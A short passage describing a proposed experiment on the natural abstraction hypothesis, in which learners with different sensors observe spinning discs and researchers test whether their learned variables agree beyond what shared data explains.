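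The researchers would then observe new runs with all the sensors at once and try to calculate each learner's variables from every other learner's, using a translator too simple to work out the physics by itself. They would repeat the comparison with separate discs, each with its own angle, speed and temperature. Patches on different discs share no natural latent, so any remaining agreement would have to come from the method of comparison.

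If the shared-data explanation is right, learners with the same kind of sensor should agree much more than learners with different kinds. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, changing the sensor should make little difference, at least for learners that have to prepare for many goals. The researchers could also check whether each learner keeps speed and temperature as separate variables or stores two mixtures of them. If the mixtures differed between learners, the disc would have determined what information they kept but not which concepts they used.
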